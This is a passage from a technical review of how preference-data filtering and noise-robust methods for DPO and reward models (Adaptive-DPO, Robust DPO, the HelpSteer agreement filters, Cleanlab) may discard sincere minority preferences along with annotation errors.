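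On the lending question, this rule would keep choices of B before any choice of A, and could make the minority look like the majority. The results also conflict with Deng, Zhong and colleagues' experiment, where the most negative pairs performed poorly. One possible reason is that Qi and colleagues measured margins with a separate model that had already been trained on preferences, while Deng, Zhong and colleagues used a small model trained on 2,000 pairs from the same dataset. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, note that the same pair often rates well by one kind of margin and badly by another. Their own rule selects pairs with a large margin under a reward model that the language model has yet to learn. It might keep the tax question, provided that the reward model scores the better answer well above the other.

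A third approach drops both extremes. *P²-DPO* (2026) keeps the central 95% of margins, for instance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues use influence, an estimate of how much training on one pair would help the model predict a separate validation set:

influence of a pair = (average loss gradient on the validation set) · (loss gradient on that pair)

A positive influence value means that training on the pair should lower the validation loss. In the experiments, pairs with low influence made the model worse, pairs with high influence made it overfit, and pairs in the middle worked best. Calculating influence exactly took about ten hours for 5,000 pairs and a model of about a billion parameters, so the method approximates it with two scores that are faster to compute and keeps pairs that are in the middle on both.

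The table compares four rules using 8-billion-parameter Llama models, all trained on UltraFeedback. The numbers are length-controlled win rates in percent on AlpacaEval prompts. Starting models, judges and opponents differ between rows, so only the two results within each row are comparable.

| Pairs kept | Share kept | Trained on all pairs | Trained on selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest held-out loss (Gao and colleagues) | 50% | 18.2 | 24.9 |
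| Largest margins (Deng, Zhong and colleagues) | 10% | 17.3 | 19.5 |
| Smallest margins (Qi and colleagues) | 10% | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| Middle of the range (Zhang, Wang and colleagues) | 64% | 78.4 | 87.1 |

Rules that keep very different pairs can all match or beat training on the full dataset, so a good benchmark score is poor evidence that the deleted pairs were worthless. To test this, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on only the pairs their rule had dropped. On UltraFeedback test prompts, the resulting model still beat its starting point 64% of the time, compared with 84% for a model trained on the selected pairs and 78% for one trained on the full dataset. In *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025), small-margin pairs helped less than others but never made a model worse than it was before DPO.

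One advantage of influence is that it makes the standard explicit, because someone has to choose the validation set. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) points out that a set favouring short answers will expose pairs that reward length, while one made by experts will identify pairs that match their judgments. If 70% of the validation choices on the lending question are for A, choices of B will count as harmful until the model's prediction for A reaches 0.7. If the validation set came only from people who prefer B, choices of A would count as harmful instead.

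Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, applied the idea to about 8,500 human choices between summaries. Deleting the 10% that seemed most harmful raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. They suggest that the harmful pairs probably go against the consensus in the training data. Such pairs would include minority preferences as well as errors.

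### Whose pairs would the filter remove?

No published study seems to have run a loss-based filter on preference data with annotator identities and counted whose pairs it removed. A simple calculation illustrates what the result might be. Suppose 800 annotators from group X and 200 from group Y answer the lending question, and 80% of group X and 30% of group Y choose A. There are then 700 choices of A and 300 of B, so a model that doesn't know who is asking predicts A with probability 0.7.

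Deleting the hardest half removes all 300 choices of B and 200 of the choices of A. The choices of A all have the same loss, so we assume those 200 are picked at random.

| Group | Choices before | Choices of B deleted | Choices of A deleted | Share deleted | Removal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 800 | 160 | 183 | 43% | 0.86 |
| Y | 200 | 140 | 17 | 79% | 1.57 |

Group Y's share of the data falls from 20% to under 9%, though the filter never used group membership. But more than half of the deleted choices of B came from group X. Counting only by group would not show that those 160 people's preferences were also removed, or that everyone left in the data chose A.

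*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset that would be good for running the count. It contains the preferences of 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who were told to rely only on their own opinions. They began with prompts written in advance, so researchers could look for disagreement on the same prompt as well as differences between countries.

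The closest evidence comes from *PADMÉ* (2026), which used automated judges to filter preference pairs and asked three people to rate 150 of them. The annotators agreed more on the pairs the filter kept than on those it removed, but they were no more confident about them. The sample was too small to detect a difference in confidence below about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 2. Still, the filter seems to have removed pairs on which people disagreed, rather than pairs they found hard to judge.

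## Adaptive-DPO: treating minority taste in images as noise

Most methods that filter or reweight preference pairs target errors or pairs too hard for the model. Adaptive-DPO, a training method for image generators, explicitly targets minority preferences too. In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) set out to suppress "minority samples", which they define to include annotation mistakes and "valid but niche preferences". Their models scored better on automated measures of image quality. But the researchers simulated minorities by flipping labels at random, and random flips resemble mistakes much more than a different taste.

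### The image that 7 of 25 people preferred

The training labels come from Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of choices between generated images. According to *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), users wrote prompts on a website, compared the resulting images, and marked either their preferred image or a tie. Zhang and colleagues trained on the second version, which has 959,000 preference pairs.

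Zhang and colleagues illustrate each kind of minority sample with one pair of images. The first prompt asks for the Titanic sinking into a glass of water. They consider the image labelled as the loser obviously better, so they count the label as an error. The second prompt asks for a fantasy illustration of a girl who used to be a cat. They showed both images to 25 people of different ages and genders, and 18 preferred the image labelled as the loser, while the other 7 agreed with the label.

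The split is 72% to 28%, almost the same as on the lending question, and there is no reason to think the 7 people made a mistake. The user who wrote the prompt presumably recorded the minority's choice, and is arguably the best judge of which image fits the prompt. Adaptive-DPO is meant to give that choice less weight.

### How the method scores a pair

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random pixels and cleaning them up in steps. Its probability for a whole image is hard to compute, so Diffusion-DPO, the version of DPO for these models, uses how accurately the model cleans up each image in the pair as a substitute for the log-odds in ordinary DPO. Let ℓ be the trained model's log-odds for the recorded choice minus the reference model's.

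FocalPO judges a pair by the current model alone. Adaptive-DPO uses several versions of the model, namely the current one and running averages of its past versions:

disagreement = 1 − average of σ(ρℓ) over the versions

variability = variance of ℓ over the versions

score = disagreement × variability

The constant ρ only adjusts the scale. Disagreement is meant to catch mistakes on clear pairs, where the model has learned the opposite from other examples. Variability is meant to catch pairs with less obvious criteria, on which the model keeps changing its prediction. The score then sets a weight and a margin:

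weight = 1 / (1 + k₁ × score)

margin = k₂ × score² + c₂, where k₂ is negative

loss = −weight × ln σ(βℓ − margin)

Pairs with a high score get a lower weight. The margin works like SimPO's, but it is largest for low-scoring pairs, so the model has to favour the apparent majority choice more strongly in those pairs. The weight matters more in practice, since removing the margin lowered the result on ImageReward, one of the automated measures, only from 0.43 to 0.41.

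Suppose three versions give a minority choice values of −0.5, −1 and −1.5 for ℓ, and set ρ to 1 for simplicity. The disagreement is 0.72 and the variance is 0.25, so the score is 0.18. With k₁ at 10, the pair's weight is 0.36. If the annotator had chosen the other image, the variance would be the same but the disagreement would be 0.28. The weight would then be 0.59, so the majority choice also loses weight, but less than the minority choice does.

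On the lending question, if the variance stayed at 0.1 and β were also 1, the prediction for A would settle at about 77% instead of 70%, ignoring the margin. If the versions came to agree, the variance would fall to zero and the prediction would return to 70%. The method can also miss an obvious mistake, because a misclick that every version contradicts equally strongly has almost no variance and so keeps nearly all its weight.

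### Results on Pick-a-Pic

Zhang and colleagues trained two openly available image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the larger SDXL. The table gives results on 500 validation prompts. ImageReward and PickScore are models that predict which images people will prefer.

| Training method | SD 1.5, ImageReward | SD 1.5, PickScore | SDXL, ImageReward | SDXL, PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | −0.15 | 20.58 | 0.51 | 22.10 |
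| Diffusion-DPO | 0.16 | 21.05 | 0.87 | 22.62 |
| Robust DPO | 0.20 | 21.13 | 0.93 | 22.66 |
| Imitating preferred images | 0.31 | 20.88 | 0.59 | 22.35 |
| Adaptive-DPO | 0.43 | 21.35 | 0.95 | 22.77 |

Adaptive-DPO beats Diffusion-DPO by a wide margin on the smaller generator. On SDXL, it barely beats Robust DPO, a simpler method that corrects for random errors.

These measures give an image the same score whoever is looking at it, so they reward common taste. Zhang and colleagues also tried relabelling the whole dataset by a vote among the original annotator and four automated scorers. Diffusion-DPO trained on the new labels reached 0.32 on ImageReward. The same four scorers supplied the test results, which gave relabelling an advantage, yet Adaptive-DPO did better without using them in training. This is good evidence that Adaptive-DPO moves a generator toward common taste, but it doesn't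 show what happened to less common tastes.

### Random flips as a stand-in for minority views

Real minority samples are hard to identify, so Zhang and colleagues created artificial ones by flipping randomly chosen labels. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered Diffusion-DPO's ImageReward result for Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 0.16 to 0.00, erasing about half of the gain from training. Adaptive-DPO reached 0.34 with 20% flipped and 0.31 with 30% flipped. Flipped labels were more common among pairs with higher scores.

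The method copes well with random errors, but a minority taste has a pattern that random errors lack. Suppose a fifth of users like flat, simple drawings and everyone else likes glossy detail. The first group's choices are consistent across thousands of prompts, so a model could learn from them what flat drawings look like and who wants them. Removing these choices takes away the evidence that anyone wants that style, whereas removing randomly flipped labels, which contain nothing to learn, only restores the original data.

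Random flipping also changes the minority's own labels. If 100 of 1,000 labels record minority preferences, flipping 20% of all labels adds 180 artificial minority labels and turns 20 of the real ones into majority labels. Of the 260 minority labels in the new dataset, only 80 are real. A method could do well on the test by suppressing the 180 artificial labels, and the result would not show how it treated the 80 real ones.

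Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their flipped labels differ from real minority data, so they also trained on the original Pick-a-Pic labels. But nobody knows which of the original labels are mistakes. Repeating their 25-person survey on a few hundred high-scoring pairs would help. If nearly everyone rejected the recorded choice for a pair, that choice would probably be a mistake. If many pairs split more like 18 to 7, the method would be suppressing minority taste.

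### The case for following common taste

A general image generator usually has no information about the user except the prompt. If 72% of users prefer one style and 28% another, always using the first pleases 72% of them, while choosing between the styles at random in those proportions pleases only about 60% (0.72² + 0.28²). Some of what the generator learns also has little to do with taste. Zhang and colleagues report that SDXL produced fewer misplaced limbs and deformed hands when trained with Adaptive-DPO.

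People with less common tastes can also describe the style they want, but this only works if the generator can still produce it. It may not be able to, since Dierking and colleagues found that language models trained on one side of a question eventually lost the ability to answer from the other side. Zhang and colleagues do not report a comparable test.

The argument is weaker when a service shows several images at once. Two images in the majority's style still please only 72% of users, while one in each style could please everyone. Common taste can also include prejudice. *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that stereotypes in Pick-a-Pic can lead a generator to draw overly feminised figures when the prompt doesn't mention gender. Its method replaces each either-or label with a probability from a reward model, because people's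 preferences vary. If the reward model is accurate, a pair with a 72/28 split counts partly toward both images.

### Corrections that assume a fixed error rate

Robust DPO does not try to identify individual bad labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same probability ε, below one half, of being the reverse of the true preference. Their loss subtracts some of the loss for the reversed choice:

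Robust DPO loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(recorded choice) − ε × loss(reversed choice)] / (1 − 2ε)

If labels really do flip at rate ε, this equals the DPO loss on the correct labels, on average. Label smoothing, an older correction, adds the second term instead:

smoothed loss = (1 − ε) × loss(recorded choice) + ε × loss(reversed choice)

On the lending question, the fitted probability of A is the total coefficient on the loss for A:

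Robust DPO: [0.7(1 − ε) − 0.3ε] / (1 − 2ε) = (0.7 − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

Label smoothing: 0.7(1 − ε) + 0.3ε

For a 70/30 split, Robust DPO with ε = 0.3 gives the majority's choice a preference probability of 0.4/0.4 = 1, the same as if everyone had agreed. With ε = 0.1, it gives 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 gives 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66.

| Recorded split | Robust DPO, ε = 0.1 | Robust DPO, ε = 0.3 | Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 |
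|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 56% | 62.5% | 54% |
| 70/30 | 75% | 100% | 66% |
| 90/10 | 100% | 100% | 82% |

Robust DPO treats any minority no larger than ε as consisting entirely of errors, even though it raises the weight of every pair. Chowdhury and colleagues show that it adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to each pair's DPO weight, while label smoothing subtracts ε. If 70 pairs favor A and 30 favor B, adding the same amount to each pair helps A more. Label smoothing instead overstates the minority. This would hardly show in the model's answers, because with β at 0.1, training would still shift the odds about 760-fold toward A.

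Robust DPO with ε = 0.3 gives exactly the right answer if everyone prefers A and 30% of annotators misclick, but if the 30% who chose B meant it, the method erases their preference. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that ε is known and suggest choosing it by cross-validation, comparing results on held-out data. On the lending question, accuracy on held-out choices would be 70% for every ε, and the loss would be lowest at ε = 0 even if some of those choices were misclicks.

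Estimates of the error rate have the same problem. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites work that puts noise in HH-RLHF above 25%. With ε = 0.25, Robust DPO would turn a 70/30 split into 90/10. Slocum and colleagues report that two raters disagree 37% of the time on HH-RLHF. This would happen if everyone had the same preferences and each rater misclicked about 24.5% of the time (2 × 0.245 × 0.755 = 0.37), or if nobody misclicked and people split 75.5/24.5 on every pair.

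Chowdhury and colleagues had their clearest success on a task without this ambiguity. They had a model write positive film reviews and used a single sentiment classifier to decide which of two reviews was better, so the original labels contained no minority preferences. After they flipped 40% of the labels, the average reward was 0.99 with Robust DPO, 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with label smoothing.

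*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to know ε. It uses losses for which the loss on a choice and the loss on its reverse always add up to the same constant. Random flips then don't change which reward model has the lowest expected loss, as long as fewer than half the labels flip. But these losses preserve only the order of the answers. One example is σ(−z), where z is the gap in favour of the recorded choice. On the lending question, if z is instead the gap in favour of A, the average loss is 0.7σ(−z) + 0.3σ(z) = 0.3 + 0.4σ(−z). This keeps falling as z grows, so the prediction for A rises toward 1, as it would if the data contained no choices of B.

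### Error rates that depend on the example

Annotators probably make more mistakes on long or confusing answers than on simple ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates a separate ε for each pair from the answers' lengths, how predictable their wording is to the model, and their implied scores. A pair has no weight when its estimated ε is 0.5, and above 0.5 the method trains on the reverse of the label.

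Xu and colleagues assume that a single human intention underlies all the labels and that outside factors, such as distraction, corrupt some of them. Their features also ignore which answer the annotator chose, so all 100 choices on the lending question get the same ε, and the fitted probability is again (0.7 − ε) / (1 − 2ε). If contested questions tend to have the features the method associates with errors, the minorities on those questions will lose the most.

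With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, the method ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for DPO. The flips followed the same type of formula that the method fits, so the experiment again tests error removal.

Other work assumes that labels are less reliable when two answers are close in quality. In *PORT*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) define the chance of a flipped label as 1 − σ(α × gap), where the gap is the difference between the answers' true scores. Im and Li use an equivalent definition. When α is 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The flip probability on the lending question is then 0.3, and every choice of B counts as a flipped label, even if it is sincere.

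Zhu and colleagues reduce the influence of individual words that look unreliable. They also divided 128 pairs by how clearly the initial model separated the two answers. Their method learned the poorly separated pairs more slowly than the well-separated ones, while DPO learned both at about the same rate. A separate reward model agreed with 83% of the labels on well-separated pairs but only 59% on poorly separated ones. They take the low agreement as a sign of unreliable labels, but one would also expect it on contested questions.

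*PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates whether each label is correct, flipped or a tie. A sincere 70/30 split between people fits none of these categories. Luo and colleagues compared this method with their own on UltraFeedback, with 10% to 30% of the labels flipped. They used a reward model to compare each method's responses with those of a model trained with DPO on the unflipped labels. Both methods won about 54% of the time on average. With 30% of labels flipped, DPO won 34.5% of the time, and Robust DPO won 40% even though it was given the true error rate.

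PLC-DPO achieved this without finding the flipped labels. When 20% of the labels were flipped, they received 20% of its correction, as would happen if it chose pairs at random. Luo and colleagues' own method directed 43% of its correction to flipped labels and did no better. Both methods also beat DPO slightly when no labels were flipped. A higher win rate is therefore poor evidence that a method can identify mistakes, and weaker evidence still that it can tell them from minority preferences.

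## Why annotators disagree in two human preference datasets

Most preference datasets record one choice per pair of answers, so nobody can check whether a filter dropped a mistake or a sincere opinion. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair. They concluded that most disagreement came from differences in what people wanted in an answer rather than from annotators' errors.

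### How often annotators prefer different answers

Four people judged each of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref. Each person chose the better answer or called a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant. For each of 12,000 pairs in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, three to five people rated the helpfulness of both answers on a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between a person's two ratings as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

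A pair counted as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had a significant preference. Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. On 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

These percentages depend on how many people judge each pair. If 70% of people prefer A, four random annotators will disagree 75% of the time and three will disagree 63% of the time. If only 10% of people prefer B, four annotators will include one of them only about a third of the time. Misclicks could produce the same amount of disagreement even if everyone preferred A, as long as each annotator misclicked 10% of the time. The 39% figure alone therefore doesn't show that people's preferences differ.

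### What the disagreements are about

To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 random diverging pairs from each dataset and developed ten categories of causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset to check that they applied the categories consistently. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's κ just under 0.6 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

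The table shows how common each cause was among diverging pairs. The columns add up to about 160% because a pair can have several causes.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace is a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists or headings in a comparison of two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
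| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How technical an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should be | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety | A question about physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | A sum in garbled spelling | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | A video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
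| Two kinds of refusal | A question that assumes Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | A question about an algorithm in number theory | 14% | 24% |

The last row covers mistakes in the AI's answers, which some annotators miss and others consider unimportant. No row covers annotators' own mistakes, such as misclicks. Two answers nearly always differ in length or format, so a researcher could find a plausible cause for a disagreement even when someone misclicked. The table therefore shows what annotators could reasonably have disagreed about, which is weaker evidence of why they disagreed than their own reasons would be.

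Comparing each annotator's choices across many pairs could be a better test. Annotators in MultiPref judged an average of about 225 pairs each. If the same people kept choosing the shorter answer, that would be good evidence that they prefer short answers, since random misclicks would not produce such a pattern.

If the categories are roughly right, many of the preferences a loss-based filter could remove from these datasets are matters of taste. Losing them is less serious than losing a moral view, because a user who likes short answers can ask for one. But the loss could still affect many people who never think to ask. For example, Selective DPO made answers longer, and length was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets.

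Disagreements about refusals are rarer but harder for a user to work around. In MultiPref, up to a quarter of diverging pairs, or about 10% of the whole dataset, involved a refusal. HelpSteer2 had far fewer, probably because almost all of its prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had chosen to share, while some of MultiPref's came from Anthropic's harmlessness data. A dataset's prompts therefore heavily affect how much disagreement about safety it contains. HelpSteer2's annotators all lived in the United States, so people elsewhere might disagree about other things.

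### Do people repeat their own choices?

Some disagreement could come from people who would not make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when they had first called it much better and fell to 59% when they had called it slightly better.

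If people misclicked 20% of the time, that alone would explain this result, and two people with identical preferences would also disagree 32% of the time. The real misclick rate is probably lower, because switching to "about the same" counted as failing to repeat the choice. The sample was also small, and the comparisons were about how an assistant should use its memories of a user, which people may not have settled views on. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute nearly all disagreement to lasting differences in taste.

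*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM, another dataset of human ratings, where the same person gave the same answer to the same prompt two ratings at least 15 points apart. The search looked only for inconsistent ratings, so it doesn't show how common they are. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how people read the answers they were judging. People who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice disagreed with others more often, which the paper interprets as indecision. Some disagreements may therefore be close calls for the people involved, even if each has to choose one answer.

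*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) suggests that researchers consider how subjective the task is. If annotators count how often a name appears in a document, there is one right answer, so disagreement is noise. If they identify sexist language, they draw on their own beliefs, so their disagreement contains useful information as well as mistakes.

By this standard, annotators can settle some disagreements about errors by checking the facts. In an experiment for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, data from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised a reward model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. Giving annotators detailed guidelines, search engines and other tools increased the gain to 3.2 points. But checking facts can't settle a disagreement about whether the advice about necklaces should be 53 or 356 words long.

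### Reward models are decisive even when people are not

For the question about lending to a brother, a perfectly fitted reward model gives A a probability of 0.7, so its prediction still reflects the minority's preference. To test whether real reward models do something similar, Zhang and colleagues trained models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using either one combined label per pair or every annotator's label. They then tested the models on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset.

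The models scored the two answers nearly as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. For one model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, the gap was 1.57 points when annotators agreed, 1.34 when each answer had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it, and 0.86 when most annotators called a tie.

On MultiPref, training on every label made the model less confident in general but didn't teach it which pairs were divisive. Its average confidence in its favoured answer fell from 79% to 67% on pairs where annotators agreed and from 66% to 58% on ties.

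Part of the difficulty is that an ordinary reward model gives each answer only one score. Two answers with devoted supporters on each side can have the same gap as two answers that almost everyone finds similar. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained distributional reward models, which also represent how much people differ about an answer. One version gives each answer a normal distribution of scores, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The difference between the scores of A and B then has

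mean = μ_A − μ_B

variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

Here ρ is the correlation between the two scores. Zhang and colleagues based it on the share of annotators who called a tie. A score difference between −0.5 and 0.5 represents a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 represents a slight preference for A, and anything higher represents a significant preference for A. The corresponding negative ranges represent preferences for B. Training adjusts the means and standard deviations to bring the predicted share of each label as close as possible to its actual share among annotators.

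Suppose the mean difference is 0.5 for two pairs, but its standard deviation is 0.5 for one and 2 for the other. The model predicts these labels:

| Label | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A significantly better | 2% | 31% |
| A slightly better | 48% | 19% |
| Tie | 48% | 19% |
| B slightly better | 2% | 15% |
| B significantly better | under 0.1% | 16% |

On the first pair, most people see little difference or slightly prefer A. On the second, almost a third prefer B. An ordinary reward model could give both pairs the same score gap.

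To find divisive pairs, Zhang and colleagues calculated

|μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B)

where λ is a constant that they tuned on separate data. A low value means that people differ a lot about the answers compared with the gap between the means. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the method ranks a diverging pair as more divisive than an agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. They also tested a classifier that predicts how many people will give an answer each rating from 1 to 5.

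| Reward model | MultiPref, accuracy | MultiPref, AUROC | HelpSteer2, accuracy | HelpSteer2, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Rating classifier | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The best distributional model improved AUROC by about 0.16 on each dataset, with no loss of accuracy on MultiPref. But with an AUROC of 0.615, the model still puts a diverging pair and an agreed one in the wrong order 38% of the time. The result is also imprecise, since 500 MultiPref pairs would include only about 55 with significant preferences on both sides.

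Zhang and colleagues did not train a language model with these rewards. A model trained only to maximise the mean score would still favour the majority's answer. The standard deviation helps only if the developer uses it, for instance by training the model to ask a clarifying question when people want different things.

Like ordinary reward models, AI judges often favor one response even when annotators disagree. On MultiPref, a judge using the Arena-Hard prompt picked a winner for 73% of pairs where annotators agreed and 76% of pairs where they had significant preferences for opposite responses. When annotators disagreed about whether a model should comply or refuse, the judge preferred the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Benchmarks with AI judges, like those used to test FocalPO and Selective DPO, may therefore reward a model for taking one side of a contested question.

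Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from such benchmarks, and suggest that developers could remove divisive pairs from training or handle them separately. On the lending question, removing the pair would delete all 100 choices instead of only the minority's, so that question would no longer push the model toward A. The model's answer would then depend on the reference model and on what it learned from other questions.

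### How HelpSteer2 filters out disagreement

The standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out many of the disagreements Zhang and colleagues studied, so they released the individual annotations, including those on the excluded pairs. According to *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), three people first rated each answer, and two more joined if the helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. The developers kept the three sets of ratings that agreed most, then dropped the pair if the remaining helpfulness ratings for either answer still differed by more than two points.

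The last step removed about 10% of the data. Quality checks also removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with others. Together, the filtering and these checks excluded about half of all annotations. Wang and colleagues chose the two-point limit as a compromise between keeping data and reducing noise, and acknowledged that ratings can differ because people have different preferences.

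In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) applied a similar rule to direct comparisons of the same kind of answers. Annotators rated each pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and could not choose zero. The developers kept the three closest votes and dropped the 10% of pairs where these differed by more than two points. They then rounded the average vote and dropped pairs that came to zero, which were 22% of those left. This could remove a pair even when two of the three annotators agreed. If two slightly preferred the first answer and one slightly preferred the second, the votes of −1, −1 and 1 averaged −0.33, which rounded to zero. Wang and colleagues wanted to avoid pairs whose votes gave no confident estimate of the "ground-truth preference".

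Keeping the three closest votes can also conceal disagreement in pairs that stay in the dataset. If five people vote 3, 2, 2, −2 and −3, the dataset keeps 3, 2 and 2, and the pair looks unanimous. The two-point limit can never exclude a pair with five votes, because at least three of the votes must favour the same answer, and votes for the same answer differ by at most two points. If 70% of people prefer answer A, at least three of five random annotators would choose A 84% of the time, and the dataset would then usually record only votes for A.

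This filtering raised κ from 0.489 to 0.878, which Wang and colleagues present as a sign of good reliability. But deleting disagreements raises measured agreement whether or not the deleted votes were mistakes. Kraus and Kroll describe researchers who worked so hard to make annotators agree about violence on television that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

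There is a good practical case for careful filtering. A reward model based on Llama 3 70B scored 88.8% on RewardBench when trained on HelpSteer2's roughly 10,000 pairs, but 73.9% when trained on the much larger HH-RLHF dataset. HelpSteer2 also had newer answers and better instructions for annotators, so the comparison doesn't show how much the agreement filter contributed.

### Agreement filters in later recipes

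NVIDIA kept the same rule when it expanded its dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) says that votes may be more than two points apart because the task was "overly subjective" or because annotators had missed something important. The public dataset includes pairs whose votes average zero, but the researchers did not train their reward models on them.

*Omni-Reward* (2025), a project on reward models for text, images and other media, removed 15% of its samples because annotators could not agree. It also checked written criteria for the comparisons, so some of the remaining disagreements may have been about how to apply a criterion rather than taste.

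For *HPSv3* (2025), a model that predicts which images people prefer, 9 to 19 people judged each image pair in the main dataset. Its developers trained it only on pairs where annotator confidence exceeded 95%. If confidence means the share of annotators who chose the same image, one dissenter among 19 would exclude a pair. The fantasy illustration that divided 25 people 18 to 7 would, at 72%, fall far below the threshold.

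*Skywork-Reward-V2* filters preference pairs mostly with models rather than people, and keeps 26 million of 40 million. The largest filtering stage covered only pairs that people had not originally labelled, so many of the discarded labels came from AI models. Adding discarded pairs with their labels reversed raised the average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6, which suggests that many of the discarded labels were wrong by the benchmarks' standards.

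Filtering can also affect the tests. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models only on pairs where an annotator had called one answer much better, because people often changed their minds about slight preferences. This makes the test more reliable, but it no longer measures how a model handles slight preferences.

### What an error detector found in HH-RLHF

When a dataset has only one label per example, developers can't filter by agreement, but they can use software to look for labeling errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, from May 2026, used Cleanlab to estimate how many labels were wrong in five datasets. Cleanlab flagged 39% of the samples in HH-RLHF (125,334 of 321,600). Each sample appears to be a single answer with a label for whether the annotator chose it, so this is not quite the same as 39% of preference pairs.

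Cleanlab uses a method called confident learning. A model first estimates the probability of each label for every example, without having trained on that example. Each label's threshold is the average probability the model gives it on examples that have that label. For each example, the method finds the most probable label among those that reach their thresholds, and if this differs from the example's given label, it counts the example as a likely error. It uses these counts to estimate how many labels are wrong. The standard version then flags that many, starting with those the model's predictions contradict most strongly.

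For the lending question alone, the thresholds are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. When someone chose B, the predicted probability of A reaches the threshold for A and exceeds the predicted probability of B, so the method would flag the choice as an error. It would flag all 30 choices of B and none of A. It would also do this if those 30 choices were misclicks. The method assumes that each example has one true label, and it has no information about whether the annotator would make the same choice again.

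The 39% probably also includes many labels that are neither mistakes nor minority preferences. When two good answers are compared, one is still labeled "rejected", and a model given only that answer may reasonably predict that it was chosen. This could explain why the tool flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, which both consist of comparisons, but only 1% to 6% of the three datasets with ratings. If the model's predictions were random, the tool would flag roughly half of all samples.

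If the tool flags few samples, that doesn't mean people agree. It flagged 3.6% of samples in the original HelpSteer, which had one annotator per answer. In HelpSteer2, where several people judged each pair, preferences diverged on 24% of pairs.

The paper proposes excluding as many samples from training as Cleanlab flags, choosing those whose labels conflict most with the labels of similar examples. It tested this on the three datasets with few flagged labels, but not on HH-RLHF, where the method would have excluded 39% of the data. The method assumes that correct labels tend to match those of similar examples, but labels that reflect a sincere minority preference often won't. *When Data is the Algorithm* used a reward model to check labels, and the model's judgments contradicted fewer labels in a dataset of code comparisons than in general datasets. This is perhaps because a model's judgment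 is more likely to match a person's on whether code has a syntax error than on whether an answer is too long.

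## Removing annotators who disagree

Many projects screen annotators as well as labels, and discard everything a person contributed if they seem careless. This is reasonable because people paid by the task earn more if they click without reading, and one such person may supply hundreds of labels. But developers often look for careless workers by checking whose answers differ from everyone else's, and a careful person with unusual opinions can fail that check too.

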